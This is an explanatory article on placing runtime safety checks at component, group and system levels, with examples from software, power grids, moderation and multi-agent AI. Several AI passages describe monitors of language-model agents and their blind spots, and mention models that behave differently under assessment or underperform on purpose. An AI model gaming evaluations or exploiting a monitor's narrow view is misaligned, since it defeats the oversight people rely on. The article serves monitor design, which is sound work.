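# Where to place safety checks in a layered system: component, group and system monitors in software, power grids, content moderation and AI agents

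## What are component, group and system checks, and what is an emergent violation?

A safety check compares a system's behaviour with a rule while the system runs. Power grids, computer programs, social media platforms and, more recently, deployments of AI agents depend on such checks. Operators usually install them in layers, so that some monitor a single part, some several related parts and some the whole system. The choice of layer matters because a system can break a rule even when each part follows its own rules.

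Suppose two processes (running programs) on one computer may each open a shared file to write in it, but never at the same time, since simultaneous writing can scramble the contents. Each process must also open the file before writing and close it afterwards. Process A opens the file at second 0 and closes it at second 4, while process B opens it at second 2 and closes it at second 6. A check that reads only A's record finds an open, a write and a close in the right order, and a check that reads only B's record finds the same. Yet both processes had the file open from second 2 to second 4. A check needs both records on a common clock to find the overlap.

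Course notes from Wellesley College describe a version in which each part does check the shared total. An enrolment program tests whether a class is full before it adds a student. The class has 17 students and a cap of 18. Two threads (strands of one program that run at once) run the test at about the same moment, both find a free place, and both enrol a student, which leaves 19 in the class. Each test was correct when it ran, but the number of students could change before the thread enrolled its own. The usual remedy is to let only one thread at a time carry out the test and the enrolment as a single step.

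### Three levels, and three things that "level" hides

A check's level is how much of the system it covers. A component-level check covers one part, such as a process, transmission line, post or AI agent. A group-level check covers several related parts, such as two processes that share a file or a set of accounts that post the same link. A system-level check covers everything the operator can record, which for a platform excludes what its users arrange on another company's messaging service.

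Checks with the same scope can differ in view, place and authority. A check's *view* is the information it receives, which has a width (how many parts it covers) and a reach in time (how far back it goes). Its *place* is where it runs. Its *authority* is what it may do on finding a violation: write to a log, alert someone, block one action, or stop many parts at once. A check that only reports is a monitor, and one that can also block is a gate.

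A check's location, view and authority can differ in scope, even within a single device. For example, a relay on one generator may measure the frequency of the alternating current, which is nearly the same across a whole connected grid. The relay sits on one machine and can disconnect only that machine, but the frequency it measures reflects the balance of supply and demand over the entire grid. Sorting checks by location alone would group this relay with the component checks and overlook that it responds to events hundreds of kilometres away. A program that reads the logs of every server in a company once a night, and can only send an email, also has a very wide view but cannot stop anything.

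In *A Taxonomy for Classifying Runtime Verification Tools*, Falcone, Krstić and colleagues draw much the same distinctions for 60 software tools. They treat the *trace*, the recorded sequence of observations from a run, separately from where the monitor operates and from how it reacts. They call a check a "monitor" whether or not it intervenes. A monitor can run inside or outside the program it watches, either during the run or afterwards on a log. Its timing limits how it can react, because a monitor that starts after the run has ended cannot change what happened.

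### What makes a violation emergent

A strict definition of an emergent violation needs written rules, though "emergent" often means little more than "surprising". Let σ be the trace of a whole run and σᵢ the events in it that belong to part i. Each part has a rule Lᵢ, and the system as a whole has a rule G. An emergent violation is a run in which every σᵢ satisfies Lᵢ but σ breaks G. In the file example, each Lᵢ sets the order of opening, writing and closing, and G bans two open copies.

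Under this definition, whether a failure is emergent does not depend on how surprising it is. The enrolment error is emergent, although any programming teacher can predict it. A failure can also surprise everyone without being emergent. A possible example is the silent failure of alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, which was a direct cause of the August 2003 blackout that cut off 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that two processes got write access to one data structure at the same time, and the resulting corruption sent the alarm program into an endless loop. This could happen only within a window of milliseconds, and the software had run for more than three million hours without it. A manager at GE Energy, which made the software, attributed the failure to a coding error in one of the processes. If he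 was right, the failure was not emergent, despite its resemblance to the shared file, because one part had broken its own rule and a good enough check on that part could in principle have found the fault.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition for interacting language models. It counts as emergent systemic risk any collective property that arises from the interaction, that evaluations of single models cannot reveal, and that makes the system less safe, reliable or accountable. This definition doesn't require a written rule for the whole system, so it covers harms that nobody has yet thought to forbid. The lack of a rule is a drawback for placing checks, because a check needs something to compare behaviour with.

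### Leveson's argument and the objection to it

The best-known argument for looking beyond individual components comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). By her definitions, a component fails when it does not perform the function its requirements specify, and reliability is the probability that it meets those requirements over time. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Neither reliability nor safety implies the other. For example, a chemical plant can reliably make its product while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood.

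Leveson's clearest example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its landing legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told to treat such signals as a sign of touchdown, so the software shut down the descent engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, and making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash. Leveson concludes that "safety is a system property, not a component property", and that engineers must control it at the system level.

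Another of Leveson's cases, the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, fits less neatly. The ship left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Leveson stresses that the people responsible for ship design, harbour design, cargo and scheduling each decided reasonably on the information they had. However, the crew member who was supposed to close the doors was asleep in his cabin, which clearly broke a local rule. That breach alone was not enough to cause the accident, since a sister ship had once made the same crossing with its doors open and arrived safely. Shallow water, the ship's speed and an undivided car deck also contributed. Many real accidents probably require both a broken local rule and an unlucky combination of circumstances.

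These cases support the claim that rules for the parts have to come from an analysis of the whole, but they do not establish that the check itself must monitor the whole. If the lander's software had included a rule to ignore leg signals while the craft was still high above the ground, a check on that one component would have been enough.

One objection is that a failure may look emergent only because someone wrote the parts' rules badly. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby asks whether such failures are emergent "or just unexpected", and concludes that they are probably just unexpected. He attributes them to engineers' ignorance, either of a requirement that turns out to matter or of an interaction between components. For example, engineers may verify that components A and B together deliver property P, and that A and C together deliver Q. But when all three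 run together, some behaviour of C that is harmless to Q disturbs A and B, and P fails. Rushby says this is why the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

Much of the objection is right. Under the definition above, a violation stops being emergent as soon as someone gives a part a rule that the run breaks. But to follow the new rule, the parts must either share information or give up some useful behaviour. If process A must not write while B is writing, A needs information about B, which programmers usually supply through a lock, a marker that only one process can hold at a time. Alternatively, they can let A write only in even seconds and B only in odd ones. A check on each process alone then suffices, provided the clocks agree, but each process sits idle half the time even when the other has no use for the file.

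Rewriting a system's safety goals as goals for its parts does not always succeed. In *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, Black and Koopman (2009) derived subsystem goals from the safety goals of a semi-autonomous vehicle, then monitored both while it ran. The subsystem monitors detected some violations of the vehicle's goals but missed others, so meeting the subsystem goals did not guarantee that the vehicle met its own. The study covered only one vehicle, so it does not show how common this is. Part of the difficulty is that some terms used in system goals do not apply to components. Rushby, discussing their approach, notes that "collision" has no meaning for a brake or a steering unit.

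The sociologist Charles Perrow went further and argued that such accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and depend closely on one another. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that he considered only redundancy as a remedy, and that designers can also remove interactions. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors with tightly controlled handovers, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues do agree with Perrow that a safety device can itself cause harm. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, fitted as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core.

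### Three older fields

Software runtime verification checks a running program against a precise rule. The parts are threads, processes or whole services on different machines, and the harms include corrupted data, programs that wait on each other forever and leaks of confidential information. The time allowed for a check varies widely, since some monitors pause the program at every step until the check finishes, while others read a log the next day. Bugs involve no deliberate attempt to get past the monitor, although an attacker who exploits one may try.

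In power-grid protection, the parts are generators, transformers and lines. Protective relays measure things such as current and voltage at this equipment and trip circuit breakers to disconnect it when the readings indicate a fault. Engineers want to prevent both equipment damage and blackouts. A short circuit on a high-voltage line must be dealt with in a fraction of a second, which is too fast for a human to decide. Control-room staff handle slower problems across a region. In Ohio in 2003, they did not know that their alarms had stopped working. Ordinary faults, such as a line sagging into a tree, involve no attempt to evade detection.

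Content moderation means finding and acting on material that breaks the law or an online platform's rules. Posts and accounts are the parts of the system, and the harms range from fraud and harassment to organised political deception. An automatic filter can stop an upload within seconds, but human review may take days, and the delay matters much more for a live-streamed attack than for an insult. People routinely evade moderation by respelling banned words, replacing suspended accounts and spreading a campaign over many accounts so that no single post looks objectionable.

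### AI agents

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that observes an environment and acts in it, often to reach a set goal. Most current interest is in agents built on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Surrounding software lets the model use tools, keep notes and carry out actions such as running code or sending an order. A multi-agent deployment has several agents that exchange messages or share resources. One agent may hand out subtasks to specialists, a group may work on a problem as equals, or standing agents for personnel, finance and IT may each do their own job and coordinate when necessary.

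Reid and colleagues warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents," but not all their examples meet the strict definition of an emergent violation. In one, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and a purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000. This violation is not emergent because the forecasting agent made an error, though a check on the purchasing agent alone would find no fault. Bisconti and colleagues describe a case that fits the definition better, in which each model respects its own limits on data access but the combined outputs still reconstruct the protected information. They sort such risks by the number of agents, with two to five at the "micro" level and dozens to hundreds at the "meso" level, both of which count as groups here. Their scheme is conceptual and they have not yet tested it.

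Researchers have begun to apply ideas from the older fields to AI agents. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) applies runtime verification, and *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) argues that permitting each action individually does not mean the actions are permitted together. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies established safety-engineering methods to a scenario, reconstructed from public documents, involving a coding agent in a leading AI laboratory. It finds that late monitoring or intervention can make an otherwise valid control action ineffective.

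### Where the comparison is weak

Grid faults follow physical laws, so an engineer can calculate a short-circuit current in advance, and the relay setting stays valid until someone changes the grid. A software bug also stays the same when someone adds a monitor. People, however, adapt to checks, and AI agents can too. The risks that Bisconti and colleagues list include models that comply during an assessment but behave differently in use, and models that deliberately underperform under oversight. A detection rate measured on relays or program bugs is therefore a fair guide to next year's rate, but a rate measured on spammers or agents may fall because the check exists. An adversary who learns how much of the system a check monitors can also arrange a violation outside that part.

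Some rules can be checked by measurement, such as whether a current exceeds a threshold or whether two processes have the same file open. Others require judgement, such as whether a message is harassment or whether an agent had a legitimate reason to read a customer's record, and operators increasingly leave that judgement to another language model. Bisconti and colleagues warn that such a supervisor can inherit the biases of the agents it monitors. If it does, the check may miss a violation even when it has all the information it needs.

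## What can a check see in principle from each layer?

A check can respond only to the information it receives. In the shared-file example, a check on process A alone receives the same record from the harmful run as from a harmless one in which process B waits its turn. If it raises an alarm for that record, it raises a false alarm in the harmless run, and if it doesn't, it misses the violation in the harmful run. A more sophisticated check on A would have the same problem, because its input would be the same in both runs.

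Let v(σ) be the information that a check with view v receives from a run σ. Two runs σ and σ′ are *indistinguishable* in that view if v(σ) = v(σ′). A check bases its verdict only on v(σ), so it gives indistinguishable runs the same verdict or, if it decides partly at random, flags them with the same probability. If one run is harmful and the other harmless, no check with that view can reliably classify both.

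Often the records differ slightly. For example, process A might tend to hold the file longer when B is competing for the disk. A check that reads only A's record could then do somewhat better than guessing, but its result would never be certain.

### How much better than guessing a check can do

A check's *detection advantage* is the share of harmful runs it flags minus the share of harmless runs it flags. A check that flags everything, flags nothing, or flags at random has an advantage of zero.

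Let P(x) be the probability that a harmless run produces the observation x, and Q(x) the probability that a harmful run does. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible observations. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and 1 when no observation can come from both kinds of run.

No check can have an advantage greater than this distance. To prove it, suppose that a check flags observation x with probability a(x). Its advantage is

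Σ a(x) [Q(x) − P(x)].

This sum is largest when a(x) is 1 wherever Q(x) exceeds P(x), and 0 everywhere else. The advantage therefore cannot exceed the total of the positive differences. Since P and Q each add up to 1, the positive and negative differences cancel out, so the positive ones add up to half of Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|, which is TV(P, Q). The best possible check therefore flags every observation that is more likely in a harmful run than in a harmless one.

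Suppose an ordinary computer session contains 0, 1 or 2 failed logins with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an intruder's session with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The differences are −0.3, +0.1 and +0.2, so the distance is 0.3. A check that flags every session with a failed login catches 60% of intruders and flags 30% of ordinary sessions, so its advantage is 0.3, equal to the distance. No other check based on the same count can have a larger advantage. The bound doesn't account for how rare violations are. If one session in a thousand belongs to an intruder, even this check raises about 500 false alarms for each intruder it catches.

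*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) proves the bound in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful runs flagged and the share of harmless runs passed. Balanced accuracy cannot exceed ½ + ½ TV(P, Q). *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) proves the bound for monitors that inspect a system of AI agents one message or step at a time.

The distance limits how well a check can do, and a real check may do much worse. Xu tested nine language models as monitors of an assistant that sometimes answered a customer with another customer's data. In one version, the leaked value was just as plausible as the right one, so the distance was 0 and no model could do better than chance. All scored about 50%. In another, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. The distance was 1, and a 20-line program that compared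 the answer with a list of valid values scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are far behind the best current models, so the shortfall may be smaller now. Xu also found that telling the models what to look for raised their average by 25 points, which suggests that much of the problem lay in the instructions.

A check that sees only one component can partly make up for this by remembering many observations. After one toss, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is hard to tell from a fair one, and the distance between them is only 0.1. After 100 tosses, a check that flags any coin with 55 or more heads catches about 87% of biased coins and flags about 18% of fair ones. Similarly, a component check with a memory can detect a fault that shows only faintly in each event, if the events provide at least partly independent evidence.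 For such a check, x in the bound is the entire sequence of observations. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves the zero-distance case in this form for AI agents that work unattended through many rounds.

### Three random bits

Some violations leave no trace at all in any view that omits even one part. Suppose that three parts each output a random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that a run is harmful when the number of ones is odd. There are eight equally likely runs:

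- harmless: 000, 011, 101, 110
- harmful: 001, 010, 100, 111

A check on the first part sees the value 1 in two of the four harmless runs and two of the four harmful runs. The two distributions are the same, so the distance between them is 0 and the check has no advantage. The same holds for the other two parts.

A check on the first two parts does no better, because it sees 00, 01, 10 and 11 once each in both the harmless and the harmful runs. By symmetry, the same is true of any other pair. With all three bits, the harmless and harmful runs have no observation in common, so the distance rises to 1 and a check that counts the ones makes no mistakes.

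Suppose each part has its own check that raises an alarm when the part's bit is one. Each check flags half of the harmful runs and half of the harmless ones, so alone it has no advantage. If the operator treats any run that sets off an alarm as suspect, the operator catches 100% of harmful runs, since all four contain a one, but also flags 75% of harmless runs, since only 000 sets off no alarm. Together, the three checks have an advantage of 25 percentage points.

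This doesn't contradict the bound, because an operator who combines the alarms is using information about all three parts. The combination is itself a check with a wider view. It performs poorly because the rule "any alarm" discards most of the information in the alarms. An operator who acted only when an odd number of the three alarms went off would be right every time. So when someone reports that a set of local checks caught a violation, it is worth asking whether a single check caught it or a rule for combining the checks did.

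The example is contrived, and accidental failures are seldom hidden this perfectly. Cryptographers use the same arithmetic to split a secret bit among three people so that no two of them can recover it.

### Rules about a single run

How much history a check needs depends on the form of the rule. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a policy that a program may not write to the network after reading from a file. Once the program has done both in that order, nothing it does later can undo the breach. Computer scientists call such a rule a *safety property*, meaning that whenever a run breaks the rule, some finite initial part of the run already proves the breach. Despite the name, many safety properties have nothing to do with accidents. A check for the file and network policy only has to remember whether the program has read a file.

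Other rules, called *liveness properties*, require that something good eventually happens, for instance that every request receives a response. No finite record can show that such a rule has been broken, because the response might still arrive. Clarkson and Schneider explain that every rule about single runs combines a safety property and a liveness property. Engineers often deal with the liveness part by setting a deadline. "A response within five seconds" is a safety property, and a check with a clock can detect the breach.

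A rule is *monitorable*, on the usual definition, if after any finite observation there is still some continuation that would settle whether the system obeys the rule or breaks it. Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb point out in *If At First You Don't Succeed* that a monitor can find violations of a rule that some condition must always hold, but can never confirm that a system satisfies it, since the next event might break the rule. A monitor can neither confirm nor rule out that something will keep happening forever, because after any finite record the event might occur again infinitely often or never. Checking the whole system instead of one component doesn't help with such a rule, because the answer still depends on future events.

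### Rules about several runs

Some rules concern what a system would have done under other circumstances. *Noninterference*, an important one in computer security, requires that the commands of users with access to secrets have no effect on what users without access observe. A check cannot tell from one run whether the system obeys this rule, because the run doesn't reveal what the output would have been without those commands.

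Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* for rules about sets of runs. A rule about single runs is a set P of allowed runs, and a system whose possible runs form the set T satisfies it if every run in T belongs to P. A hyperproperty H is a collection of sets of runs, and the system satisfies it if T is one of those sets. Hyperproperties are more general because they can make the acceptability of one run depend on which other runs are possible.

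For example, a system might choose unpredictably between outputting 0, 1 and the value of a secret bit. It obeys the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret, since 0 and 1 are always both possible. A second system always outputs the secret bit, which breaks the policy. But every run of the second system is also a possible run of the first, so a check that sees only one run can never prove that the system breaks the policy.

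Many runs can still provide strong evidence. If the first system chooses each of its three options with equal probability, its output matches the secret two-thirds of the time, so it would match in all of 20 runs with a probability of about 0.0003. Xu distinguishes these two kinds of limit. A harmless system may always be able to produce the record in question, which rules out proof, but the distributions can still differ enough for a check to be right most of the time.

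Two runs can prove a leak in a deterministic system, which always gives the same output for the same input. If the public inputs are the same and only the secret differs, any difference in the public output must come from the secret. But a system in use normally produces just one of these runs. When Xu asked language models to imagine the other, their balanced accuracy stayed at 50.4%, and their imagined output matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. When Xu instead reran the request with the other customers' data changed, and gave the models both outputs with a rule for comparing them, their balanced accuracy reached 90.0%.

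If the system is partly random, two outputs may also differ by chance, so a check needs repeated runs to tell whether the secret affects the output. Xu shows that the number of runs required grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the total variation distance between the output distributions under the two secrets. Halving this distance therefore quadruples the number of runs.

Achilleos and colleagues work out which additional rules a monitor can check when it observes several runs of the same system, and how many runs it needs. Under one of their rules, a server must not start in a state that allows it both to receive a query and to close the connection. No single run can reveal a violation, but two runs can, if one starts with a query and the other with a closure. Observing several runs isn't always enough. Suppose that, after receiving a query, the server must not be in a state that allows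 it both to answer and to allocate memory. One run may show a query followed by an answer, and another a query followed by a memory allocation, but the server might have reached a different state after the query in each run. To establish a violation, the monitor also needs the information that receiving a query always leads to the same state.

A monitor can also construct runs that it needs but has not observed. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) proposes that the people who write the rule supply functions that generate alternative or idealised runs, which the monitor compares with the observed ones. The monitor can then check some security and concurrency rules that it could not check from observed runs alone, but its verdict depends on those functions being right.

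### Which layer can see which violation

The table sorts violations by the smallest view in which a check could tell them from harmless behaviour.

| Violation | Narrowest level that can see it | History needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Local:** one event in one part is a breach | Component | None beyond the event and the current rule | A process writes to a file that it has no right to change |
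| **Sequence:** one part's events are a breach in their order or sum | Component | The part's earlier events, or a sufficient summary of them | A program reads a private file and later writes to the network |
| **Relational:** the states or outputs of several parts do not fit together | Group, including every part that the rule concerns | Often only the current states, on a common clock | Two processes have the same file open for writing |
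| **Aggregate:** acceptable amounts add up to an excessive total | Group or system, including every contributor | Current amounts, or a running total if the limit covers a period | Eight 2 kW heaters run on a circuit with a limit of 15 kW |
| **Cross-run:** the breach shows only when several runs are compared | Any level that includes the relevant inputs and outputs | At least two runs, and often many | Changing a secret input changes a public output |
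| **Outside-boundary:** the harm happens where the operator records nothing | None | No amount of the operator's own history is enough | A fraudster meets a victim on one platform and takes the money through another |
| **Check-caused:** checks that each work as designed combine to do harm | Group or system, including the checks' own actions | The recent actions of the checks and their effects | Two relays each disconnect an overloaded line, and the town that depends on both loses power |

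The classes of violation can overlap. In the enrolment example, having too many students in a class is an aggregate violation with a relational cause. A program could detect the excess by counting the students afterwards, but to prevent it, the program has to control how the two threads interleave.

The classification also depends on where the operator draws the lines between parts. If an operator treats two processes as one component, their conflict over a file becomes a local or sequence violation of that component, although the harm is the same. Detection still depends on whether some check receives both processes' records.

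A single sensor can sometimes detect when a group exceeds its combined limit. A circuit breaker at the start of a household circuit measures the total current because the current for every heater on the circuit passes through it. If a hundred programs send data over a hundred separate connections, the data doesn't pass through any single point where it can be measured. The operator has to collect the figures from each connection or give each program a quota, which removes the need for a combined measurement but is less flexible.

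For outside-boundary violations, the operator might still find indirect signs, such as a message asking the victim to continue the conversation elsewhere. The total variation bound also applies to these signs, so if honest users send the same message just as often, it provides no evidence. A check can detect the harm itself only if the operator obtains outside records, for instance from a bank or the victim.

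A system-wide check can miss a violation caused by other checks if it records the state of the equipment but not what those checks did. In a power grid, it might record that two lines are out of service but not that protective relays disconnected them. It would then have trouble telling an equipment fault from an unfortunate combination of protective actions, and the two need different remedies.

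### Several observers with partial views

The table assumes that a group or system check receives the records of all its parts in one place. Often several local observers each see only some of the events, and someone has to decide whether their observations are enough. Control engineers study this problem with *discrete-event systems*, models in which a system changes state through a sequence of events. Each observer records only certain types of event, so an observer that records only a's logs the sequence abbab as aa.

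*Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures* (Qiu and Kumar, 2005) considers observers that cannot communicate. A system is *codiagnosable* if there is a fixed number n such that, within n steps after any fault, at least one observer can be certain of the fault from its own log. An observer can be certain if every possible run that produces the same log contains a fault. Codiagnosability fails for the three random bits, and for any violation that no single log reveals.

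An observer can also become certain of a fault too late to prevent harm. In Qiu and Kumar's example, a normal run contains one event a, followed by any number of b's. After a fault, which no observer records directly, a happens twice. One observer records the a's and can be certain of the fault as soon as the second a occurs. That is too late if the second a is itself the dangerous event, but it leaves time to act if the danger only comes with the next event. Qiu and Kumar call a system *safe-codiagnosable* if some observer can always be certain of a fault before the system becomes unsafe. They give methods for testing both conditions on a finite model of the system. For a fixed number of observers, the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the model, but each additional observer makes the test much slower.

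In *Distributed Observation Problems* (2004), Tripakis lets the observers send their complete logs to a central point after the run. A violation is *jointly observable* if someone with all the logs can always tell whether the run obeyed the rule. Joint observability fails exactly when some good run and some bad run look the same to every observer. In the simplest case, one observer records a's, another records b's, and the rule allows ab but not ba. Both runs leave a single a in the first log and a single b in the second, so pooling the logs does not reveal the order. The logs of A and B in the shared-file example would have the same problem if neither recorded the time.

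Pooled logs can still reveal much more than any single log. *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, by Tripakis and Rudie, gives an example that can be restated as a theatre that may admit one person for each ticket sold. The box office records sales and the door records admissions. In a good run, sales and admissions alternate, while a bad run follows the same pattern but ends with extra admissions. If there is one sale and two admissions, the box office's record fits a good run with one ticket, and the door's record fits a good run with two. Neither record alone shows that anything is wrong, but comparing the two totals always does.

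Designers would like to know in advance whether a system's logs will be enough. Tripakis proved that this problem is *undecidable* with two or more observers, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every finite-state system and rule. An earlier proof of his uses Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about a stock of dominoes that each have one word on top and another below. The player must lay some of them in a row, with repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom lines spell the same text. No algorithm can tell whether this is possible for every stock of dominoes, since the shortest solution might be extremely long. The puzzle resembles joint observability because both require finding two sequences that agree in everything the observers record.

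Undecidability rules out a general method, but engineers can still settle the question for many particular systems. The problem is decidable with a single observer. Tripakis shows that it is also decidable when the parts run independently, so that events in different logs could always have happened in the opposite order. In that case, a check on pooled logs can enforce only rules for which the order of events in different logs doesn't matter. For any other rule, the observers must also record the order, for example with synchronised clocks.

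Tripakis and Rudie examine a stricter condition that they call "at least one can tell". For every run, some observer must be able to determine from its own log whether the run was good or bad. An algorithm can always test whether a system meets this condition, but the condition excludes systems such as the theatre, where someone has to compare the logs.

Observers can usefully share some information without pooling their logs completely. In *Intersection-based architectures for decentralized diagnosis of discrete event systems*, Takai and Yamamoto (2026) study a system in which each local observer sends a coordinator a list of the normal states consistent with its log. If no state appears on every list, something must have gone wrong. In one of their examples, a factory must put each job through operation 1 and then either operation 2 or operation 3. Both observers record operation 1, but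 only the first records operation 2 and only the second records operation 3. If the factory skips both 2 and 3, the first observer's log is consistent with a normal job that went through operation 3, and the second's with a normal job that went through operation 2. No normal job fits both logs, so the coordinator detects the failure. Software monitors can combine their observations in a similar way by exchanging messages during the run.

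A gate faces a harder problem than a monitor because it must decide before the event. An example from Tripakis and Rudie can be read as a rule about payments. There are three possible runs, pay-pay, approve-pay and pay-approve-pay, and only the last is legal. One observer sees only payments and the other sees only approvals. An auditor with both logs can always identify the run afterwards. But after the first payment in pay-pay, the payment observer cannot tell whether an approval has followed, and the approval observer cannot tell whether any payment has been made. If they cannot communicate, neither can block the second payment without also blocking a payment in the legal run.

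Ritsuka and Rudie (2022), in *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems*, show that a general method for solving any one of these three kinds of problem would also solve the other two. It follows that if scattered controllers may combine their decisions in any way, no algorithm can decide for every system whether they could keep it within its rules. An algorithm exists for some restricted ways of combining decisions.

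### What totals and averages hide

The results so far favour wider views, but a check that covers more parts often receives less detail about each. Suppose one battery in a bank of ten is at 70°C and the other nine are at 20°C. The average is 25°C, the same as if all ten were at a harmless 25°C. A system-level check that receives only the average cannot distinguish these cases, but a thermometer on the hot battery can do so immediately.

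Clarkson and Schneider make a similar point about response times. Requiring the average response time in every run to be under a second is stricter than requiring the average over all runs to be under a second. If 999 requests take 0.1 seconds each and one takes a minute, the overall average is about 0.16 seconds, so the service meets the overall target even though one user waited 600 times as long as the others.

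The total variation bound explains why this kind of loss is permanent. Any check that works on a summary can also work on the full records by computing the summary first, so the best check on the full records is at least as good as the best check on the summary. Once the operator discards the individual temperatures, no later analysis of the average can recover them.

Whether a summary omits information a check needs depends on the rule. In the three-bit example, the number of ones is enough because the rule concerns only whether that number is odd, but it would not help find which part produced a one. A summary of the current state can also lose evidence that a log would keep. In Takai and Yamamoto's factory example, once a job has left the plant, the lists of possible states no longer show whether it went through the required operations. The coordinator has to compare the lists while the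 job is still there, whereas the complete event logs would still reveal the failure later.

Even when a layer keeps all the detail, a real check may not make the best use of it. Xu tested two checks that look for leaks by running a request twice with different secret data and comparing the responses. The narrow check compared only the information the customer had asked for. It caught 99.7% of leaks there but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. The broad check compared the whole response and caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but it also flagged 75.7% of harmless cases because the assistant often worded the same answer differently the second time.

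Xu's model illustrates how difficult this trade-off is. Suppose a response has 100 separate elements, each with a 10% chance of changing for innocent reasons, and a leak is equally likely to appear in any of them. A check that raises an alarm whenever any element it compares has changed does best by comparing only nine or ten, and even then its balanced accuracy is below 52%. If the response has more elements, the best number to compare stays the same and the accuracy falls further towards 50%. A better remedy is to reduce innocent variation, for example by comparing the facts in the two answers instead of their wording.

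## How do software monitors catch a violation spread over several processes?

The shared-file example relied on a common clock. Two processes on the same machine share a clock, but processes on different machines use separate clocks. An ordinary quartz clock can gain or lose a second or so a day. Computers correct their clocks over the network, but the clocks on two machines may still differ by several milliseconds, and a process can open and close a file in less time than that.

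A monitor can't observe the whole program at a single instant, because messages take a variable time to arrive. Suppose it asks A and B whether they have the file open, and both reply that they do. A may have closed the file after replying but before B opened it. The monitor therefore has to work out from the records which events could have coincided.

### Which event came first

In 1978, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed ordering events by cause instead of by clock. An event *happened before* another if it came earlier in the same process, if it was the sending of a message and the other was its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects the two. Events that no chain connects are *concurrent*. One of them may well have come first in real time, but no one can tell which from the messages.

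Suppose A and B run on different machines, exchange no messages, and each open the file once and close it once. Four events occur, and there are six ways to merge the two records into one sequence:

- In two sequences, one process closes the file before the other opens it, and nothing is wrong.
- In the other four, both processes open the file before either closes it, which breaks the rule of *mutual exclusion* (only one process at a time may have the file).

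The complete records of both processes fit some sequences of events in which the breach occurred and others in which it didn't, so a monitor with those records still can't tell whether it occurred.

A monitor can use messages between the processes to work out whether both had the file open at the same time. If A sends B a message after closing the file, and B opens the file only after receiving it, then A closed the file before B opened it, and they cannot have had it open at the same time. If instead each process announces that it has opened the file, and each receives the other's announcement before closing it, then both opened the file before either closed it. Both therefore had it open at the same time, which is a violation.

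### Consistent cuts and snapshots

A *cut* divides each process's record into a past and a future. It is *consistent* if, for every event in its past, everything that happened before that event is also in its past. In particular, if a message has been received in the past, it must also have been sent in the past. Each consistent cut represents a state that the whole program could have passed through, given the records.

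Inconsistent cuts can be misleading. Suppose account A holds £100 and account B holds £50, and A sends £30 to B. An auditor who records A before the transfer leaves and B after it arrives finds £100 and £80, a total of £180 instead of £150.

Mani Chandy and Lamport published a method in 1985 for recording a consistent cut without stopping the program. It requires that messages between any two processes arrive in the order in which they were sent, and that none get lost. The method has three steps:

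1. Any process can start. It records its own state and sends a special message, a *marker*, to every process it can send to, before it sends anything else.
2. A process that receives a marker for the first time records its own state at once and sends out markers in the same way.
3. After recording its state, each process also records the messages that arrive from each neighbour until that neighbour's marker arrives. These messages were in transit at the cut.

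If A starts the snapshot, it records £100 and sends the marker ahead of the £30. B receives the marker first and records £50, so the total is £150. If B starts the snapshot, it records £50 and begins recording what arrives from A. If A sends the £30 before B's marker reaches it, A records £70 and B records £30 in transit, so the total is again £150.

The recorded state may never have existed at any one moment, although the program could have passed through it if the same events had happened in a different order. Snapshots therefore work best for conditions that stay true once they become true, such as a deadlock, in which processes wait for one another forever. If the program was deadlocked when the snapshot began, the snapshot shows it. But an occasional snapshot will probably miss two processes having the same file open at once for only a few milliseconds.

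### Possibly and definitely

To catch brief violations, a monitor has to examine all the consistent cuts, not just one. Robert Cooper and Keith Marzullo defined two kinds of detection for this in 1991. A condition *possibly* held if at least one ordering of the events consistent with the records passes through a state where the condition is true, and it *definitely* held if every such ordering does. In the case without messages, A and B possibly had the file open together, but not definitely, while after they exchanged announcements, they definitely did.

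If a monitor raises an alarm whenever a harmful condition "possibly" occurred, it will miss no breach that the records allow, but it will raise some false alarms. Even a false alarm can be useful to a programmer, because it shows that nothing in the program's messages prevented the overlap, which might occur in the next run. An alarm on "definitely" is a much safer reason to stop a program, but it would miss most breaches between processes that seldom communicate.

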